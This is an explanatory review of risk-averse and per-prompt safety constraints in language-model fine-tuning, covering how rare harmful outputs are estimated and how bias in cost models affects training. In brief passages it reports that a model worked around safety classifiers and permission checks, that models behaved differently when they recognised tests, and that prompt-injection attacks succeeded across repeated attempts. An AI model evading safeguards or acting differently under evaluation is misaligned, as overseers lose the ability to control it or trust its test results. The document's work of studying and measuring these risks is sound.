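*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduced RA-RLHF, an early method for language models that applies CVaR to a single reward instead of a separate cost. RA-RLHF generates a batch of responses to different prompts, keeps those with the lowest rewards, and updates the model with PPO on these alone. In practice, the tail is therefore pooled across prompts.

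If training used only the worst responses from the start, the model might have too few good ones to learn from. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive examples and uses full batches at first, then gradually reduces the share of each batch it keeps until it reaches the chosen fraction.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone or potentially toxic text without toxicity. On the most negative film-review prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The gap between the two trained models is only moderately larger than the variation between runs, but RA-RLHF also scored better on both toxicity tasks and with GPT-J. RA-RLHF made the text slightly less fluent than ordinary RLHF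 did, and training on a smaller share of outputs, those with the lowest scores, raised the reward but reduced fluency further.

These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst of many responses to one prompt would be. RA-RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. A tail objective can't explain this by itself, because no model can have a higher average than one that fully optimizes the average. The filtering probably made training more effective in some other way, perhaps by concentrating it on prompts where the model still had more to learn.

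### One model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF needs a new model for each fraction α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose how cautious it is at the time of use. The training objective calculates CVaR within each prompt and then averages it over prompts and risk levels.

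For a score G that is better when higher, the same CVaR formula becomes:

CVaR = max over η of (η − E[max(η − G, 0)]/α)

For each prompt and risk level, a small network predicts the best threshold η, the value below which a share α of responses fall. When α is 20%, training lowers the predicted threshold if half the responses fall below it and raises it if only 10% do. All responses above the threshold count equally, while each point by which a response falls below it is weighted by 1/α. This is in effect another rectifier, with a learned threshold for each prompt.

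Because the threshold network learns from all prompts, it can locate each prompt's tail with fewer responses than it would need from that prompt alone. Targeting a small fraction α of the worst responses is still difficult. The paper's bound on the squared error of the network's gradient grows with 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% makes the bound 100 times larger.

Liu and colleagues adjust the language model itself by mixing five sets of small parameter changes in proportions that depend on α. These sets add about 1% to the parameters of Pythia-70M, the very small model in their main experiments. They trained it at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at levels in between. The table gives the average cost within the worst 20% and the worst 80% on their safety task, with the paper's sign reversed so that lower is safer.

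| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Before training, with the risk level stated in the prompt | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| RA-RLHF trained for the worst 90% | −5.6 | −8.7 |
| RA-RLHF trained for the worst 10% | −8.5 | −9.1 |
| RA-RLHF trained for the level tested | −8.6 | −9.2 |
| Risk-conditioned model | −8.5 | −9.2 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched models trained for each level, and a separate language model judging safety also rated them similarly. But an adjustable setting was of little use on this task, because the model trained for the worst 10% did almost as well over the worst 80% as one trained for that level. Caution reduced performance more on the film-review task, where the most cautious RA-RLHF model scored 0.79 over the worst 80%, compared with 0.91 for the model trained for that level.

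The safety task measured only harmfulness, so it doesn't show whether cautious settings made the model less helpful. The objective averages over prompts and sets no limit for any single prompt, so a very good tail on one can offset a bad tail on another. Liu and colleagues warn that users could weaken safety by choosing a less cautious setting, and they recommend restricting the available range in high-stakes uses.

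### Applying a risk measure at every token

A method can also account for risk while a response is being generated. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses nested risk measures, which reapply CVaR or a similar measure at each token. Suppose each of two tokens adds a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean total is 1, and the worst half of the totals average 1.5. A nested measure takes the worst half at each token, which is a cost of 1, and gives a total of 2. The nested measure is therefore more cautious, and the difference can accumulate over a long response.

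The RSA method first trains the model for helpfulness and then for safety, using pairs of responses as in DPO. The safety loss adds a term that measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from those of the helpfulness-trained model. With an ordinary average, this term would be a sum of KL divergences, one per token. RSA replaces the average with a risk measure that puts more weight on the tokens whose probabilities have changed most unfavourably. The tail in the loss therefore consists of possible next tokens ranked by a probability ratio that stands in for cost, rather than complete responses ranked by a cost model.

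In the practical version, Zhang and colleagues also use a large fixed multiplier instead of searching for one that meets a limit. They then average the parameters of the helpfulness-trained and safety-trained models. The mixing ratio sets the final balance between helpfulness and safety, so the method doesn't guarantee a particular CVaR, either for each prompt or overall.

The RSA experiments used Alpaca-7B as the model to train and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge its responses. RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF and SACPO, and its safety scores varied less. But the safety test had only 83 prompts. With one response to each, the worst 5% would be about four responses, too few to measure rare failures reliably.

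A further test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on R-Judge, a set of 569 multi-turn interactions. The CVaR version of RSA scored 68.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 62.5% for SACPO. RSA identified 81% of the harmful cases and SACPO 83%, but RSA correctly accepted 49% of the harmless ones, compared with 23% for SACPO. This test measures how well a model recognises harmful behaviour, not how well it avoids rare harmful responses of its own.

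## Does a limit met on the training prompts hold on new prompts, and how can that be checked?

All of these methods enforce their limits on a set of training prompts, usually with only one or two sampled responses to each, but users send other prompts and get other responses. A limit on an average still holds fairly well on new prompts. A limit met on every training prompt holds on most new prompts but not all, and a developer has to run a separate test to find out how many.

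### What carries over from the training set

*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* defines what a learner can infer about a constraint from samples. Suppose the training examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner finds the best model that meets the constraints on them. With enough examples, the model will, with probability at least 1 − δ, meet an average constraint on new data to within ε and meet a pointwise constraint, which applies to each example separately, on at least a 1 − ε share of new data.

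Both results need a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class of models is. Learning without constraints needs the same number, so by this measure constraints don't make learning harder. But the formula gives no usable number for a large network. If d were three billion, roughly the number of parameters in Llama 3.2-3B, an ε of 0.1 would require hundreds of billions of examples.

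No method can guarantee that a limit holds on every new prompt, so any guarantee must exclude a small share of them. If one user prompt in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 5,318 prompts, the size of the first-round set in Safe RLHF, has a 59% chance of containing none. Training on such a sample provides no direct information about that kind of prompt. A constraint imposed on every training prompt therefore becomes a chance constraint, one that holds with high probability, over the prompts that users send.

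Training may also miss violations on the training prompts themselves, because it relies on sampled responses. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, two sampled responses are both safe 81% of the time.

Boero and colleagues show that the exceptions can also be severe. In their example, each case has a number x between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose the largest number θ that does not exceed any x that can occur. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is 0. A learner with N samples chooses the smallest x among them, and a new case has an x below that with probability only 1/(N + 1).

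The size of θ depends on how x is distributed. If all values of x are equally likely, 1,000 samples typically give a θ of about 0.001. If values near 0 are extremely rare, with P(x ≤ t) = e^(1 − 1/t), then θ is about 0.13 with 1,000 samples and about 0.07 with a million. In this second case, the increase in samples cuts the share of violations a thousandfold but only roughly halves the worst violation. Boero and colleagues conclude that no single learning rate holds for all distributions. Their cap on multipliers restores one but lets some examples exceed their limits.

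Average constraints also raise difficulties on new prompts. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) reports that earlier guarantees for training with multipliers fix the class of models in advance, which leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Rahimi and colleagues let the class grow with the data, which removes the error in favourable cases. They also prove that for classes this flexible, no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution.

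Their analysis covers kernel methods, which are simpler than neural networks. Once a language model is trained, testing it on new prompts is more informative than any of these bounds. Checking a limit on an average takes relatively few prompts, such as the 4,000 in HC-RLHF's safety test.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a share q of a model's responses is unsafe. The probability that n independent test responses are all safe is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives:

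q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all n test responses are safe, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If one is unsafe, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

If the tester draws one response to each of 3,000 random prompts, the bound means that at most 0.1% of all responses are unsafe, but a few prompts could still produce an unsafe response every time. If the tester instead draws all 3,000 responses from one prompt, the 0.1% bound applies only to that prompt.

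To cover both, a tester might want to show that at most 0.1% of prompts have a risk above 0.1%. If that were false, the overall failure rate would be more than 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. Ruling out a rate that high takes three million safe responses.

| What the test shows, with 95% confidence | Test without failures | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of all responses are unsafe | 3,000 prompts, 1 response each | 3,000 |
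| One particular prompt has a risk of at most 0.1% | 1 prompt, 3,000 responses | 3,000 |
| At most 0.1% of prompts have a risk above 0.1% | 3 million prompts, 1 response each | 3 million |
| The same | 3,150 prompts, 3,000 responses each | 9.5 million |
| All 5,318 prompts on a fixed list have a risk of at most 0.1% | 5,318 prompts, 3,000 responses each | 16 million |

Spreading the responses over more prompts takes fewer responses in total, but it requires millions of different prompts. If failures do appear, repeated responses to the same prompts are needed to tell whether a few prompts fail often or many fail rarely.

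The judge also has to be very accurate. One that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses would produce about three false alarms in a test of 3,000, so even a perfectly safe model would usually fail. If the judge misses half of the unsafe responses, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

### Small risks over many uses

A prompt with a 0.1% risk produces an average of one unsafe response in 1,000 uses. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a test of 1,000 responses would miss the problem about 37% of the time. In a million uses, the prompt would produce about 1,000 unsafe responses.

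A 95% chance of no failures in a million uses requires a risk of about 5 in 100 million per use. Confirming this by sampling would take about 58 million safe responses.

Rates that look negligible in a test can matter in use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A million completions could still include close to 100 such cases.

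### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much can be missed by checking only one response per prompt. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they generated one response with greedy search and then sampled 10,000 at a temperature of 1.

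| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of results is very sensitive to errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would be counted in that column. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on its responses, but some of the counts may still be too high.

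Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the change. Each harmful response from the altered model counts as:

(its probability under the original model)/(its probability under the altered model)

Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001, the ratio of the original rate to the altered one. In 100 samples the answer appears about 20 times, so the estimate is about 20 × 0.0001/100 = 0.002%, which matches the original model's rate.

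The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. But it needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to confirm with 10,000 direct samples.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random prompt leads to a particular next token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu always take the model's most likely next token, so only the prompt is random. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if each of six steps has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole event has a chance of one in a million.

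On very small models with one to four layers, some older methods often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Another older method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the overestimating method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

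### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer can also try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than the test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in three steps:

1. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if no single response has shown it.
2. They take the ten highest values and fit a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts in which a value that high appears about once.
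3. They extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

Because of the double logarithm, the exponent of p, written as a power of ten, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but understates the total risk. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to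 all the scores.

The average error was still a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so these large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities. A smaller experiment counted any response that contained key information, and its forecasts were right in three quarters of cases about whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50%.

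Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case from their own risk estimates, and the forecasts closely matched the results. But they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set only 2.3 times as large. Both sets probably contained versions of the same requests, which makes the forecast easier than one for new kinds of requests.

### Reporting results over repeated attempts

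A safety score based on one response per prompt estimates the average risk. Repeating each attempt k times and counting the prompts that fail at least once estimates a different quantity:

E[1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ]

Together, the two figures give some idea of how risk varies between prompts. Suppose two models each fail 4.7% of the time. If the first always fails on 4.7% of prompts and never on the rest, the chance of at least one failure in k responses to a prompt stays at 4.7% for any k. If the second has a 4.7% risk on every prompt, that chance rises to 99% at k = 100.

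The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives such figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

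The model lies between the two extremes. In some cases it failed after several attempts, while in more than a third it did not fail in any of the 100. The single-attempt average of 4.7% does not show this difference between cases.

Developers differ in whether they publish results for repeated attempts. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or at 1 and 200, while OpenAI gave a single score. Google published no injection benchmark, and Meta published one without results for repeated attempts. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report results at that number. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

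The number of responses needed per prompt depends on what is being measured. *The Instability of Safety* recommends up to ten, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common verdict among 20 only 92.5% of the time. Ten responses are usually enough to identify the most common verdict, but a prompt refused in 17 of 20 responses counts as refused even though three responses were not refusals. If all ten responses are safe, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an unsafe response to that prompt is below about 26%.

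### When the prompts change

All of these estimates assume that users send the same mix of prompts as the tester. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. k may stay small under ordinary changes in what users ask, but not when people search for prompts that cause failures, because they can repeatedly send a prompt that made up one in a million of the test set.

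A bound measured in one setting may not hold in another, too. VentureBeat reports that a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack's success rate in the coding environment, but this bound doesn't apply to the graphical interface. Similarly, Willison (2026) says that 6,000 failed injection attempts offer "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. The rule would give a bound of 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

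Results by topic help when the mix of topics in the prompts changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 attributes a slight fall in the rate of harmless responses mainly to requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who expects more requests on one of these topics can give its results more weight, which isn't possible with only a single average.

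A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or by how much, so the test results are hard to correct for it.

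A limit on each prompt's risk is more reliable than a limit on the average risk when the mix of prompts changes. If every prompt on a list has a risk of at most 0.1%, the average risk of any mixture of them is also at most 0.1%, even if an attacker chooses the mixture. But the guarantee covers only the exact prompts on the list. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%.

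## What is gained and what is lost by enforcing safety prompt by prompt?

An average limit lets a model do more harm on some prompts if it does less on others. If harms simply add up, this flexibility lets the model be as helpful as possible for a given total harm, and setting a separate limit on every prompt reduces that helpfulness somewhat.

### The argument for one price on harm

Suppose the cost measures harm in a real unit, such as expected injuries, and only the total matters. Two prompts are equally common. One asks about medicine doses: a full answer has reward 10 and harm 2, while a cautious answer has reward 2 and no harm. The other asks for a dangerous party trick: a full answer has reward 1 and harm 2, while a refusal has neither. The developer accepts an average harm of 1. Leaving out the KL penalty, the best models are:

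| Rule | Full answers on medicine | Full answers on the trick | Average reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit of 1 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 1 |
| Limit of 1 on each prompt | 50% | 50% | 3.25 | 1 |

Both models do the same total harm, but the first is much more helpful. To reach a reward of 5 with the same limit on every prompt, the developer would have to raise that limit to about 1.8, which would increase total harm by almost 80%.

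The difference arises because allowing one more unit of harm raises reward by 4 points on the medicine prompt but by only half a point on the trick prompt. A single multiplier λ applies the same penalty per unit of harm to every prompt, so training allows harm only where each unit adds at least λ points of reward. With a separate λ(x) for each prompt, the penalty varies, and shifting some harm from one prompt to another could make the model more helpful without increasing total harm. Economists argue for a single carbon tax over equal caps on every factory for the same reason.

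An average also weights each prompt by how often people send it, whereas a per-prompt limit is equally strict on a question that one person asks once a year and one that thousands ask every day.

### Why harm may not work like a budget

The argument holds only if costs measure the amount of harm. The scores in Safe RLHF instead reflect how confidently annotators would call a response unsafe and how they would rank it against others, so a score of +10 doesn't mean twice the harm of +5.

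Developers can partly fix this by changing how they define the cost. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give every violation a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, so the limit is the permitted rate of violations. They tested this on a grid-based game, simulated driving and mathematics, not on harmful text. The single penalty weight then applies to a quantity people can interpret, although an insult and a recipe for poison count equally.

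Negative costs are a separate problem. A very safe answer to one user doesn't undo an injury to someone else, so the efficiency argument doesn't justify letting one offset the other. The argument supports a positive limit on the average of max(C,0). RePO is closer to this than its per-response constraint suggests. At any fixed λ, its ideal model is the most helpful one (after the KL penalty) among models with the same average rectified cost or less. RePO stops very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it still penalizes harm at the same rate on every prompt.

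The deepest objection to averaging is that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Most people wouldn't accept instructions for a biological weapon in return for slightly better answers to a million cooking questions. A defender of averaging can reply that such a response should have an enormous cost, but someone has to choose that number, and annotators' comparisons of ordinary responses provide little basis for it. A ban only requires deciding which responses to prohibit. Developers can also combine the two approaches by banning a short list of severe harms and limiting the average cost of the rest.

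Setting the same limit on every prompt doesn't protect people equally, because prompts don't correspond to people. The victim of a scam may never have used the model, and the scammer can try a hundred different prompts. Fairness is therefore a weaker argument for per-prompt limits than it may seem. Their practical advantage is that they still hold when someone deliberately chooses the worst of the prompts covered.

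### Would a tighter average limit do as well?

Someone who rejects the efficiency argument might still keep the average limit but make it stricter. Dai and colleagues introduced their adjustable limit to control how likely harmful responses are.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* gives some idea of what a strict limit can do. With an average limit of −10, Safe RLHF raised the safe rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 55% to 93%, while the seven versions of RAD reached between 88% and 97%. An average limit alone therefore achieved most of the improvement. The best version of RAD, which targets the worst 10% of costs, had about half as many failures as Safe RLHF.

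Those failures were unevenly spread across prompts. Safe RLHF's responses were safe on 96% of the prompts where they had a higher reward than the starting model's, but on only 61% of the others. The overall safe rate implies that this second group contained roughly 9% of the prompts but about half of the unsafe responses. For the version of RAD that targets the worst 10%, the two rates were 98% and 92%.

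The RePO results also leave open the possibility that a tighter limit on average cost would achieve similar safety. Peng and colleagues report the average cost and safe rate of two starting models and the six models they compared after safety training. Across these eight models, the relationship is close to linear. Each one-point drop in average cost goes with an increase of about 2.6 percentage points in the safe rate, and no model is more than four points from the line joining the two extremes. On Llama 3.2-3B, RePO's safe rate was 14.7 points higher than Safe RLHF's, and the difference in average cost alone would predict a gap of about 14 points.

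This is only a correlation among eight models, and the cost model that guided the training also produced both figures. Still, it suggests that Safe RLHF might match RePO's safe rate if a stricter limit lowered its average cost to RePO's level. It is harder to say how much helpfulness Safe RLHF would lose as a result. RePO kept or slightly raised the average reward on both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it and still had a higher average cost.

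A fair test would start both methods from the same model and use the same prompts, cost model, learning rate and reward scale. It would train Safe RLHF at several limits, say 0, −5, −10 and −15, and RePO with several maximum values of λ, each with a few random seeds. Researchers could then compare the methods at equal helpfulness. Sampling many responses per prompt would show whether the remaining failures are concentrated in a few prompts, and scoring the responses with a separate judge would keep the evaluation from depending on the cost model used in training.

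Few experiments vary the limit. Chittepu and colleagues did so for HC-RLHF and found that Safe RLHF missed its two strictest limits, −9 and −12, so a stricter limit may also need longer or better-tuned training. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that processes text and images, with three limits on the average probability of harmful help. A separate language model then judged the responses to 1,037 adversarial and 100 harmless prompts not used in training.

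| Limit on average harm in training | Harmful responses to new prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 3% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3% |

Tightening the limit reduced harm with no visible increase in refusals, though 100 harmless prompts are too few to detect a change of a few percentage points. The 20% limit had almost no effect because the model soon met it and the multiplier fell back to zero. The model had not met the 5% limit when training stopped after 80 steps, and its estimated harm was 9%.

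Each row comes from one training run, and runs vary a good deal. With the 10% limit, harm fell from 10.8% to 5.1% with a second seed and from 10.0% to only 9.8% with a third. Han's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no response can receive the large credits possible in Safe RLHF. The study also includes no per-prompt method for comparison.

### What random errors do

All of these limits apply to a cost model's scores rather than to harm itself, and the choice of constraint determines which scoring errors matter. Random errors mostly cancel in an average. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 5,318 scores has a standard error of about 0.03.

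Rectifying stops this cancellation. If a safe response's score is too low, the rectified cost is still zero, but if the score is high enough to be positive, the response gets a penalty. For a true cost c and normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the mean rectified cost is:

E[max(c + error, 0)] = s · φ(c/s) + c · Φ(c/s)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. With s = 2:

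| True cost | Mean score | Mean rectified score | Share of scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| −3 | −3 | 0.06 | 7% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.40 | 31% |
| +1 | +1 | 1.40 | 69% |

Suppose every response has a true cost of −1, so the model already meets the per-response constraint. Noise would still raise RePO's λ by about 0.04 per step with the step size used for Alpaca-7B, taking it from 1 to its maximum of 15 in about 350 steps. At λ = 15, a response with a true cost of −1 would lose 5.9 points of reward on average, while one with a true cost of −5 would lose only 0.06. Noise therefore brings back some of the pressure for extra caution on already safe answers, which rectifying was meant to remove.

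Rectifying also limits the damage when the cost model mistakenly scores a harmful response as safe. In an ordinary average, a mistaken score of −20 can offset four responses with costs of +5. The rectified cost counts every negative score as zero, so the harmful response is still missed, but the error doesn't offset the costs of other responses.

Many cost model errors affect a whole topic. Suppose a cost model scores every answer about locks 3 points too high, and 1% of prompts are about locks. The overall average rises by only 0.03, but a harmless answer about locks with a true cost of −1 scores +2, so any per-prompt or per-response limit of zero would forbid it. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because every answer to the prompt has the same error. If the model instead scored the topic 6 points too low, harmful answers with a true cost of +5 would score −1 and pass under every constraint.

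### How accurate are the cost models?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the Safe RLHF cost model makes these topic-wide errors because it reacts to alarming words. In one of its examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says this can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this response at 0.80, on the unsafe side. It also scored a refusal to help someone get into government databases at 0.70, apparently because the refusal described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

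Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on about 2,500 responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. Under their labels, any information with a possible malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user's intention. To compare the two cost models, they trained theirs on the Safe RLHF training data and then tested both on 1,000 examples from the matching test data.

| Cost model | Safe responses classified correctly | Unsafe responses classified correctly |
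|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

This gives the Safe RLHF cost model an accuracy of 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues report between 84.5% and 95.6% for the models from their three rounds. These results can't both be right for the same scores and threshold. A model that flags nearly every response and misses no unsafe ones may simply have a badly set threshold. Peng and colleagues used the first-round cost model and found 44% of Alpaca-7B's responses safe, close to the 47% that human annotators found on a different set of prompts. A model that rejected nine in ten safe responses couldn't have produced the 44% figure unless it also accepted many unsafe ones. The large gap in the table is therefore weak evidence that keywords are the main problem.

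Human review supports the same conclusion. Both cost models classified 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF language model, and a human expert checked the ones each accepted as safe. The CS-RLHF cost model accepted 786, and the expert agreed on 90.8% of them. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94, and the expert agreed on 91.5%, so its "safe" verdicts were about as reliable but far less frequent.

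The cost model's errors also limit what any constraint that relies on it can achieve. The expert judged 6.2% of the CS-RLHF language model's responses unsafe even though its own cost model had accepted them. A model could therefore satisfy the per-response constraint every time, as measured by this cost model, and still give about one unsafe response in 16.

### The five-response counterexample

Pandit and colleagues also argue that training on comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero. In their example, one response is very safe, with cost C₁ = −0.9, and a second is safe but slightly less so. Comparisons push the second cost, C₂, above C₁, while the "safe" label pushes it below zero. Five responses form ten pairs but have only five labels, so comparisons can outweigh labels two to one. In that case, training loss is lowest when C₂ is about +0.1, which wrongly marks the second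 response as unsafe.

The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't have this imbalance, because it includes both labels again for every pair. Each pair then contributes one comparison and one copy of the second response's label, and the best value of C₂ satisfies:

σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), so C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45

The response is still scored as safe no matter how many pairs there are. The counterexample shows a real risk with losses in which comparisons outnumber labels, but it doesn't explain errors in the Safe RLHF cost model.

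Some evidence also favours comparisons. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost with the output of a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite, with their classifier leading to safer language models under both training objectives. The data and base models differed, so neither result settles which kind of cost model is better. A cost model has to rank responses, so that training can encourage the safer ones, and place them correctly relative to the limit, but it may do only one of these well.

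### When the scorer's bias sets the limit

Han studied what happens when a scorer ranks well but gets the overall level wrong. If the scorer's average is b above the true rate and the limit is ε, training can only settle in one of three states:

- **The multiplier stops at a positive value below its cap.** The true rate is then ε − b, not ε.
- **The multiplier falls to zero.** The true rate is ε − b or lower, and the limit has no effect. This can happen when the scorer underestimates harm.
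- **The multiplier reaches its cap.** The true rate is ε − b or higher, and the cap determines the result.

With a limit of 10%, for example, a scorer that reads 5 points too low allows a true rate of 15%.

The experiments limited harmful help on harmful prompts and refusals on harmless prompts to 10% each. The main scorer, the open language model Qwen3.5-4B, estimated an average refusal rate of 18% on responses where the labelled rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, the estimate could meet the 10% limit only if the true refusal rate were −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, and training pushed the model to refuse less even though it rarely refused harmless prompts. This pressure worked against the limit on harmful help.

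Han corrected the scores with a function fitted to a few hundred labelled responses, which changes the scores without reversing their order. Over three seeds, 8.9% of responses to new prompts were harmful without limits, compared with 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 4.8% with the corrected one.

A further test distorted the scores of Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a yes/no statement is true. Raising a probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into about 0.5, and cubing it turns 0.1 into 0.001. Neither change affects which of two responses scores higher. The distortion applied only to the limits and their penalties, not to the basic reward.

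| Scores used for the limits | Final harm multiplier (one seed) | Harmful responses (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, p^0.3 | 10, the cap | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.4 | 7.5% |
| Corrected with labels | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, p³ | 0 | 12.2% |

Underestimating harm disabled the limit in every seed, but overestimating it did surprisingly little damage because the cap kept the penalty tolerable.

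The correction worked best when applied only to the limits and their penalties. It gives many similar responses identical scores, so also using it in the basic reward removed differences that training could learn from, and harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in one seed. This may help explain why Dai and colleagues' classifier did poorly, if it separated safe responses from unsafe ones well but ranked responses less finely.

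One correction fitted to all prompts isn't enough for per-prompt limits. It could bring the average bias to zero while leaving answers about locks scored too high and answers about drugs scored too low. The developer would need labels for each topic, and ideally for each prompt if the limit applies to every prompt.

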